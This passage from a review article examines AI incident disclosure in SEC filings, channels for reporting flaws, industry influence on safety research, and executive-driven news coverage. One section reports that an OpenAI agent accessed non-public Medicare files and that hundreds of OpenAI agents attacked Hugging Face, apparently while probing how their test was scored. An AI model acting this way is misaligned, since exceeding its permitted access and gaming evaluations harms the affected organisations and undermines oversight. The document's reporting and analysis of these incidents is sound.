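4. They checked whether the company had disclosed the incident's risk type before the incident began, and whether it did so in its next regular filing. A report of the incident itself in a filing about current events also counted as disclosure afterwards.

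Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company registered with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings both before and after. They divide as follows:

| | Company had disclosed the risk type before | Company had not disclosed it before |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed it afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Company did not disclose it afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about harmful content from its AI. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type before or after.

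Across the study, companies disclosed the risk types of 67% of system failures, in which a system makes an error, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to the supply of reliable information, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. For 165 of the 169 harms of this kind, the company never disclosed the risk type.

On average over the ten years, half of the incidents went undisclosed, but disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For system failures, the share fell from 61% in 2016–2019 to 19% in 2024–2026. For harms to social systems, it barely changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

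Companies seem to have learned little from their own incidents. The researchers counted 972 times that a company began disclosing a type of risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at that company. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings. The study didn't count blog posts or press releases, so companies may have acknowledged more incidents there.

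### Checks on the match

A match means only that the company named the right kind of risk, so a stricter test would find less disclosure. Two language models rechecked 94 incidents that had matches in company filings from both before and after the incident. Each model classified the matched passage as describing the harm in 89 cases, but almost half of the valid matches were very general. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure of an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations.

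The 2% figure for harms to social systems is more sensitive to the choice of categories than the figure for system failures. When Allmendinger and colleagues replaced their 24 risk types with seven broad domains, the share of harms to social systems that went undisclosed fell from 98% to 58%. When they counted any mention of any AI harm, it fell to 33%. For system failures, the three shares were 33%, 33% and 20%. The researchers defend the narrower categories because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would otherwise count as a warning about damage to the whole information system. This seems reasonable, and companies disclosed harms to social systems less often than system failures under all three methods. But the 2% counts only disclosures of the same type of risk, and in most of the other cases companies did mention some AI harm.

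The gap could also have arisen because some companies disclose many risks and others few. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. If companies disclosed without regard to the kind of harm, they would have disclosed the risk in advance for 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to social systems, but they actually did so for 62% and 1%. The gap also persisted within the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds, and when the researchers dated incidents differently.

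Anthropic's Claude models did most of the coding. Their coding closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. Anthropic does not file with the SEC and is not among the companies compared.

OpenAI was also left out for the same reason, although it is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The match also removed most cases of malicious use, such as scams with faked videos. These make up 43% of all recorded incidents but 8% of those in the comparison, partly because the records often don't include a company name. The results therefore describe large listed companies, and five of them (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents.

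### Why investors hear about some harms

Much of this is unsurprising, because companies write these filings for investors. A crash in automated mode can lead to a recall, a lawsuit and a fall in the share price, and Tesla had disclosed the risk type in advance for 93% of its incidents. People who suffer discrimination or lose their privacy can sometimes sue or complain to a regulator. But when a change to a search engine weakens a country's press, the damage is spread across the public, and few individuals have a legal claim. Even when companies disclose a risk, they often describe it as a risk to themselves. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type a company disclosed at some point, the relevant passages mentioned no harm to anyone else.

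Financial materiality does not fully explain which risks companies disclose. Amazon had disclosed the risk type in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of its 72, although some of these incidents injured workers. A single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company of that size. The researchers couldn't observe costs, so they cannot tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or had a cost that the company did not disclose.

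Companies also omit some harms from documents other than their SEC filings, so writing for readers other than investors may not be enough to correct the omission. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and coded 539 documents, including annual reports and material on AI governance, with the same 24 risk types. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all. Discrimination was among the risks companies acknowledged most. Almost none acknowledged that AI could concentrate power, although experts had rated this among the most severe risks. Some of the research group's funders are in the sample, but the researchers state that none of them influenced the work.

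Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that financial materiality is not enough as a test for disclosure. One could object that securities law exists to protect investors, and that regulators should protect everyone else. They reply that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that publicity can change behaviour. For instance, injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also propose that public authorities fine companies for harms to society, which would make those harms financially material. Filings would then cover the harms that authorities choose to punish, so they could still omit harms to people without influence over the authorities.

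### Reporting a flaw from outside

Outsiders often find problems before they cause an incident. Longpre and colleagues call these problems "flaws", meaning conditions or behaviours that could let a system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. They compared twelve reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

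Many of the researchers interviewed did not know that developers had reporting channels, or which one to use. The rules on what counts are often unclear. Google, for example, defines four categories of attack through prompts (the instructions users give a model) but accepts only three of them in its main reporting programme. The amount of information required also varies widely, from 7 items on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on that of MITRE, an American research organisation. There is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models may have to complete a separate form for each. Few reporting systems give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children, so a person trying to help could break the law.

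As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a single form whose reports can go to many recipients. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not take the report. Otherwise it shows only the questions relevant to the case, six of which are compulsory. The form produces a machine-readable file that the reporter can keep or send to any combination of developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default.

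A common form would save expert reporters a lot of repeated work. It is not known whether it would lead to more reports or faster repairs, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. The people they consulted came mainly from North America and Europe, and worked for developers, universities, security bodies and policy organisations. A welfare claimant or a parent might need a different form, or help completing this one. A common form also cannot make a developer act on a report or publish it.

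### Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents

None of these channels helps if nobody outside the company notices the event. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

The government depended on OpenAI for its account of the event. It could in principle examine the portal's own records, but it first needed a reason to look. Anyone the files concerned had no access to either side's records. A database that relies on news reports could not list the event until someone told the press.

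More is known about the attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published reports on it on 26 August.

Hugging Face could report what had happened on its own systems without waiting for OpenAI, but OpenAI was in the best position to connect the attack with its agents. METR studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored. That kind of analysis requires the agents' records, so even the outside investigators depended partly on OpenAI. But readers could compare OpenAI's account with those of others, and Hugging Face had made the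 attack public before OpenAI identified its own part in it.

Hundreds of agents attacking a technology company are easier to detect than one agent opening files, so Hugging Face was not necessarily more vigilant than the Australian government. A duty to report promptly would have removed only part of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI took at least 44 days to discover the event, and a legal deadline that began at discovery could have shortened only the time after that, which was between 10 and 40 days depending on when in August OpenAI found out. The event would have been discovered sooner only if OpenAI had monitored its agents more closely or the portal's operators had detected the access themselves.

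## Who writes and funds AI safety research, and what evidence it accepts

Research papers are a major source of evidence on how AI models fail and how to make them safer, and many of the tests in system cards come from them. Other researchers usually review a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, but nobody has to review a system card. However, reviewers see only the papers that researchers have the resources to write and choose to submit. Studying a large model takes money, computing power and sometimes data that only its developer has. Critics of the field worry mostly about the influence of the companies that build the models and of a community of researchers concerned with catastrophic risks.

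### Papers and citations from AI companies

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington. The researchers used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. They split the credit for each paper by authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received credit for half the paper and half its citations. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2026.

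Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. The companies' lead mostly disappears when papers are counted instead, and only Google DeepMind published more than every university. Across all generative AI research, the companies wrote 1,527 papers after the split and the universities 3,578, so the companies had 30% of the papers. They had 60% of the citations, which gives them a representation ratio of 2 when their share of papers is the benchmark.

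Citations measure attention, not correctness. Researchers who use a company's method or model normally cite the paper that introduced it, and so do critics who think the paper is wrong. Companies also publish tools that much of the field depends on, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, and researchers cite the papers on these tools for years. A single paper can change a company's total considerably. The dataset lacks an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, and adding its roughly 13,000 citations would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters.

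Strauss and colleagues chose these eleven institutions because they contribute heavily to research. They left out universities outside the United States, Chinese developers, government institutes, and independent evaluators such as METR. The companies' 30% share therefore applies to the papers in this sample, not to the whole field.

The companies' citations came mainly from work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and on testing, mostly before release. Research on bias was far more prominent at the universities. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 67 of the companies' generative AI papers (4%) and 217 of the universities' (6%) contained any of these words. Six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with effects on behaviour,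 such as persuasion or flattery by chatbots, and none of these covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

The search terms were narrow. A paper on diagnosis, for example, counted only if its title or abstract included "hospital", "health insurance" or "clinician". The true shares are therefore probably higher, but the comparison between companies and universities is more reliable because the same search was used for both. Companies published relatively many papers on one subject, factual and coding errors, with 24 against the universities' 28. Such errors make a product less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to study them.

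Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on excessive concern with existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival. Commercial incentives can hardly explain why the universities' share was only two percentage points higher. The researchers also give a simpler explanation for the universities, which is that academics cannot see how people use the products because the companies rarely share their usage records.

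A gap in published research can also hide work that a company has kept to itself. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about making better use of human feedback in training, which also makes a chatbot more helpful to customers. None was specifically about the dangers of interactions between AI systems. But the paper also notes that companies sometimes have good reasons not to publish safety research, since an attacker could use it to get around safeguards. Companies may also want to keep results from competitors, or may not think writing a paper is worth the effort. Strauss and colleagues found some signs that the institutions in their sample published less in 2024 than in 2023, with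 an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind.

### Research that companies pay for

Companies also fund research by people they don't employ. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Industry funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, industry funded 10% of papers, while public bodies and non-profits funded 51%.

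These figures cover all AI research and end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot show who pays for safety research today. They are also a lower bound, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a grant and may not mention free computing time or access to a model. Counting financial ties of any kind gives much higher numbers. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that 59% of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in top journals had at least one author with such ties to large technology companies.

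Papers with industry funding received a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. The researchers also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups. This second comparison is less convincing because the percentages appear to be each group's h-index (the largest number *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) divided by its number of papers. An h-index normally grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favours small groups, and industry-funded papers were the smallest group.

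The study also tests whether industry-funded papers disproportionately cite one another. They cited one another about two percentage points more than papers with other funding cited them. However, papers with public or non-profit funding, and papers with no funding, favoured their own group even more strongly. There is therefore good evidence that industry-funded papers attract attention, but little that their authors are unusually isolated from other researchers.

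### How companies can influence results

Companies can influence science without anyone committing fraud. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens, drawing mostly on examples from social media companies and older industries such as tobacco.

One way a company can bias a field, even if every scientist in it is honest, is by choosing whom to fund. Scientists differ in their methods and opinions, so the company can fund those whose methods tend to produce results it likes, then leave them to work freely. The money helps them publish more and win promotion, and later they review other people's papers. Drug companies did this in heart research, where they supported scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective.

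Readers can allow for such ties only if authors disclose them. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged money from the company. These figures suggest that disclosure is incomplete, since many of those people will have published more than one paper, but they don't give a rate of non-disclosure because they compare people with papers.

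Companies also control data. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before it emerged that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta had left these users out deliberately, but the academics had no other source to check the data against.

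Selective publication is harder to detect from outside. Company researchers generally need approval to publish, so favourable results can reach journals more easily than unfavourable ones. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents that they said showed the company had hidden research on risks to children, including children who used its virtual-reality headsets. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

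The choice of statistical test can have a similar effect. Scientists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In one study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers used a looser limit of 10%. A later collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter test, which adjusted for the number of comparisons. The researchers found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who stopped using the platform. The probability of a fall at least this large by chance was 1.5% before the adjustment and 7.6% after it, so they did not call the result significant, though it would have been under the 10% limit. The stricter test is good practice and the looser one is the problem, but a reader who compared the two studies would get too favourable a picture of the company.

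Finally, companies hire researchers. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter of the AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry. Some later return to universities with publications based on data that nobody else could use, which help them become editors and reviewers. Employers also have power over what their researchers publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models.

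The comparison with social media is limited because outsiders could never run Facebook's ranking algorithm themselves, whereas anyone can question a chatbot and check many of its developer's claims about how it behaves. Claims about its effects on users are much harder to check without the developer's records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to require independent ethics approval and full disclosure, and reviewers to ask whether a company could have seen the results before deciding to take part. They don't want to end cooperation with companies, which gives academics access to data they could not get otherwise.

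### The AI safety community and its funders

Besides companies, the AI safety community is another concentrated voice in this research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who described it as an epistemic community, a group whose members share methods, a vocabulary and a view of what counts as knowledge. Its members are most concerned with long-term and catastrophic risks. They draw on overlapping networks of funders, and the community developed mainly outside universities. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats preventing human extinction as a moral priority.

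Private foundations could influence a field the way Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe for companies, because the process doesn't depend on a profit motive. If a few foundations mainly support researchers who share their view of which risks are largest, that view will spread even if every grantee is sincere. Funders can also help define the subject. Delaney and colleagues based their categories of safety research on seven main sources, including a research agenda from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work.

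It is hard to say how much such foundations pay for, because Gnewuch and colleagues count non-profit and public funders together. Their 51% includes national research councils as well as private donors. Critics of the safety community also have philanthropic backers. For example, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the work of Strauss and colleagues.

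Critics of the safety community mainly complain that its concern with disasters that may never happen takes money, talent and attention away from harms happening now, mostly to people with little power. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also trace the community's ideas about intelligence back to eugenics.

Some well-known scientists have answered the complaint about priorities. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that extinction was not "something in the very distant future" and that other issues would cease to matter after it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that the replacement of humans by smarter machines is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. This reply is sound if they are right about the danger, since extinction would also kill the people the critics want to protect. The disagreement is therefore largely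 about how likely such a disaster is and how much present research can do to prevent it, and the movement's intellectual history cannot settle either question.

The community can also reasonably argue that researchers trying to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened have no victims to interview, so they have to test models or reason from theory. But this defence covers only a small part of the safety research at conferences. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 safety papers at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. Another 72% were about understanding how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Many of these methods apply to chatbots that people already use, and researchers could study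 those people now.

The conference papers may not fairly represent the safety community's work. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where a community that grew up outside universities may publish much of its work.

### The divide between safety and ethics

Research on harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions is usually called AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields work together. They began with about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

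In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. The share was lower for each field separately, at 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, because a collaboration between the two fields counts once in the overall total but also once in each field's total. More than a quarter of the collaborations involving a safety researcher were therefore with an ethics researcher.

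Other results in the same study also make the divide look less severe. In its network, 51% of authors had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller stress that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration arises because a few researchers have very many co-authors.

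A better sign of separation is the share of pairs, each with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, that are linked by a chain of at most five collaborations. That share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, so the two fields are further apart than chance would predict, though not isolated from each other. Co-authorship also doesn't show which researchers read each other's work.

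Some of the distance may come from different ideas of what makes research useful. According to Roytburg and Miller, engineers complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a model. Ethics researchers could answer that a problem still exists even if it is hard to quantify.

### Evidence in safety and ethics papers

Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics to see what researchers in AI safety and AI ethics study and how. They used a language model to classify each paper by subject, type of method and type of evidence, based on its title and abstract. Safety grew from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics, which stood at 6.0%.

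| | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Automated metrics are scores a computer can calculate without asking anyone, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses. They are easy to run and repeat, but they can't measure what a person does after a refusal. Ethics papers used evidence from people much more often, although nine out of ten also had no data from participants.

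Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, 6 of them merely as an attribute in a dataset, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro conclude that AI safety's idea of catastrophe leaves out harm to Black people. They draw on the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he represented all of humanity.

One objection is that their definitions produce this result. They classed research on discrimination and other harms to people as ethics, and research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk as safety. A paper on racial bias in a chatbot therefore counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Silva and Oduro chose this narrow definition of safety because it is the main one used in developers' safety frameworks. They concede that it is "partly true by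 construction" that race research falls under ethics. The same applies to the contrast between 11% and 78%, because if ethics means research on harm to people, most ethics papers will mention harm to people.

To get around the problem, they use three measures that they regard as independent of the classes. The number of safety papers that mention race is not really independent, because the definitions had already excluded most papers on racial bias from the safety class. Their measure of vocabulary is better, and by that measure only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race described the harm in the language of safety. However, the language model that assessed the vocabulary was also given each paper's class, which could have affected its assessments.

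Place of publication is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the text. Three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all papers but 55% of those focused on race, a representation ratio of about 22. The four machine-learning conferences published 76.5% of all papers and 12% of those on race, a ratio of about 0.15.

Silva and Oduro also compared their classes with those of Roytburg and Miller, whose definition of safety includes the robustness and explainability of ordinary models. Among the 4,317 papers that both studies classified, Silva and Oduro put 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers under ethics too. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27% under safety and 10% under ethics. They put the other 63% under reliability or general machine learning and did not code papers in those classes for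 race, so they could have left out a paper on a cancer detector that works badly on dark skin.

The count of 8 covers only safety research in the narrower sense, and only abstracts, so we don't know how often safety research in the broader sense deals with race. But the choice of definition doesn't fully explain the count. The narrow safety class includes 91 papers that test models for harmful or untrustworthy behaviour, including biased and unfair outputs, and race was not a central or substantial topic in any of them.

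The definitions also don't explain why so few safety papers use evidence from people. Misuse involves a person, and a safeguard works only if it changes what that person manages to do, so researchers could study both with participants.

### Why studies with people are rare

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked researchers in AI safety and ethics why they do so few studies with participants. They surveyed 93 people, recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, and interviewed 17 of them. Respondents did technical research, studied AI in its social setting, or worked on governance or philosophy. Those in every group valued studies with participants more than they practised them.

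Respondents rated how much each of twelve obstacles had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time had the highest average rating (2.6), followed by lack of money (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8). Ethics review, the approval that universities usually require before research on people, averaged only 1.0. Technical researchers rated it higher, at 1.6, perhaps because they have less experience with it.

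Studies with people can cost far more than computational ones. One interviewee gave up a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond when they work with AI after losing a grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. These are single examples, and many studies with people cost much less than $300,000. Studies with people also take longer. A researcher can finish an automated test in a few months, while recruitment alone may take several rounds, and one interviewee had to screen out scammers who posed as qualified participants. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the results are ready.

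Researchers' training also affects what evidence they accept. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods at 1.9, compared with 0.9 among those who study AI in its social setting. They also collaborated least with other disciplines. Some were suspicious of interviews and other qualitative research, which one of them thought might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Junior researchers depend on supervisors, and several had supervisors who discouraged research involving people or saw no value in it. One woman in a theoretical research group avoided such studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research".

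Ethics review received a low rating overall, but sectors differ. Companies and non-profit organisations often have no ethics board, which interviewees said makes it harder to do research with people, especially on risky subjects. One non-profit manager gets around this by funding student fellowships at universities. Large technology companies have sometimes gone ahead without ethics review. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, journals routinely waive the requirement for ethics approval when a company did the research, and X's researchers ran experiments on millions of users without asking for their consent. A university team would probably not get permission to repeat such an experiment.

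The people who responded to Bo and colleagues' survey may be unusually sympathetic to research with human participants, especially the 17 who volunteered for an interview. About 71% of the respondents worked in academia and 91% were in North America or Europe, so the results may not apply to company staff or to researchers elsewhere. Even these interviewees had doubts about the quality of existing studies. One called the trials of how people work with AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and others thought that students and paid online workers were poor substitutes for the people a system affects. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to a technical study to make it look more valid than it is.

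## Company statements and executive interviews in news coverage

News reports reach more people than research papers and appear much sooner. Many start from something a company published or an executive said. Analysts and academics then draw on the same statements, so the views of a few executives can appear in the press, policy advice and research.

### From statement to citation

Coverage often starts with an essay, an interview or a product launch. Reporters summarise the statement, other outlets repeat it or comment on it, and policy analysts and academics later cite it. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 20,000-word essay on the risks of AI called *The Adolescence of Technology*. The next day, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) called the essay a must-read in *Fortune*, though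 more for its remedies than its warnings. A writer for the business news site Quartz compared it to a threat assessment but said it also reads as a "positioning statement". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an analysis of the essay's lessons for legislation. One was that legislators should match the humility Amodei showed in stressing that nobody fully understands the technology.

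Academics also use executives' statements as data. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analyses texts from the heads of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, their chief technology officers, and partners at large investment firms. It deliberately leaves out chief scientists, academics and journalists because it studies people with direct power over money and development. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. The witnesses included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft, as well as academics, media executives and former insiders.

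Company and executive statements are sound evidence for studies of what the speakers say. But an author who cites an executive's essay for a fact about AI adds no new source for that fact. Critical studies also increase the number of publications based on executives' words, even when their authors reject everything the executives say.

### Why reporters quote executives

Executives' views are easy to obtain. Amodei published a second essay in June 2026 and a third in September, and all three are free online. Other executives post their reactions on X, where reporters can quote them without calling them. Such easy access matters more when newsrooms are short of staff. J. Scott Brennen, who led a study of British coverage described below, linked the state of AI reporting to economic disruption in the media and cuts to specialist science and technology journalism.

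Executives' statements are also newsworthy because executives can act on them. If the head of a leading AI company calls for slower progress, the company may change its plans. A professor who calls for the same thing may know as much about the risks but can't delay the company's models.

Finally, executives know things that outsiders don't. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Only people inside the companies can directly observe how much of that work AI now does, so reporters have good reason to quote a developer about it.

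Companies decide which outlets get interviews, and an interview gives an outlet quotes its competitors lack. To get or keep that access, a reporter might accept the company's timing, agree to avoid a subject, or drop a hard question. Such bargains are plausible but usually private, and there is little evidence of how often AI reporters make them.

An exclusive interview doesn't necessarily add an independent source either. Amodei spoke to CBS the same weekend he published his September essay, and the interview provided new quotes from the same person. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) is mostly his own words.

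### Counts of who gets quoted

Few researchers have counted the sources in AI coverage. The Reuters Institute's *An industry-led debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Industry provided 33% of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. This was nearly twice the share from academia and six times the share from government. 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

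Accounts of the study differ on what the 33% measures. According to the institute's announcement, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a third of articles were based on industry sources. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that a third of the unique sources were from industry. His version is probably right, since he co-authored the study. If "unique" means that each person counts once, however many articles quote them, industry's share of all quotations could be higher than 33%.

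Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, but industry made up only 33% of sources, about half its share of subjects. The comparison is rough because one figure counts articles and the other counts sources, but it suggests that much of the imbalance arises when editors decide what to cover, since a reporter writing about a product launch will naturally quote the company.

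In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) studied *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 for the New Protagonist Network, which investigates the technology industry's influence on reporting. She found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, with the rest including academics, officials and civil society groups. Of the people mentioned, 61% were from industry and 3.5% were from civil society organisations.

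Barakat also looked at how the newspaper described its sources. Several articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". She argues that this wording implies expertise belongs in industry. But "outside" can also mean that an expert is independent of the company in the story, and readers might trust the professor more for that reason. Her example from coverage of a lawsuit is more persuasive. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies hate speech on the platform, and a judge dismissed the case. The article quoted the group's chief executive on the right to do such research, then moved on to Musk's other lawsuits without discussing the growing restrictions on researchers.

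Barakat doesn't report how many articles or quotations she examined, or whether a second person checked her coding. Her results cover one newspaper for three months. Comparing them with the British figure doesn't show that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024, because the two studies covered different countries and counted sources differently. There seems to be no comparable count for 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether reporters now quote more people from outside the industry.

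### How OpenAI's vocabulary varies

Companies also choose the words they use to describe a problem. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) compared 424 articles on OpenAI's website with 180 publications that the company wrote or co-wrote. The material dates from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, while 31 of the publications (17.2%) did.

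Wilfley and colleagues give two explanations for the difference. One is that academic and other outside partners give OpenAI more reason to discuss ethics. Of the 30 publications the researchers examined closely, OpenAI wrote 13 with such partners, including two of the three with the most mentions. The other is that readers of research papers expect some reference to ethics, while the website addresses the general public. Length may also explain part of the difference, because research papers are usually longer than web articles and have more room for any given word.

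The language of the website also changed over time. The researchers grouped related words, so "safe" includes "safety" and "safely".

| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
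| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Mentions of safety rose almost elevenfold between 2022 and 2024. These are raw counts, so part of the increase may mean that OpenAI published more, but that cannot explain why yearly mentions of ethics stayed in single figures. The ethics counts may be slightly too low. They add up to 16, which is the number of articles that used an ethics word, but five of those articles used one more than once. Correcting this would make little difference next to hundreds of mentions of safety.

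The row for "policy" shows a more serious problem with counting words. In 2017 the word mostly had its machine learning meaning, the rule by which a program chooses its actions. By 2023 it often meant company rules or government proposals. Word counts can also miss articles that discuss bias or fairness without using the word "ethics".

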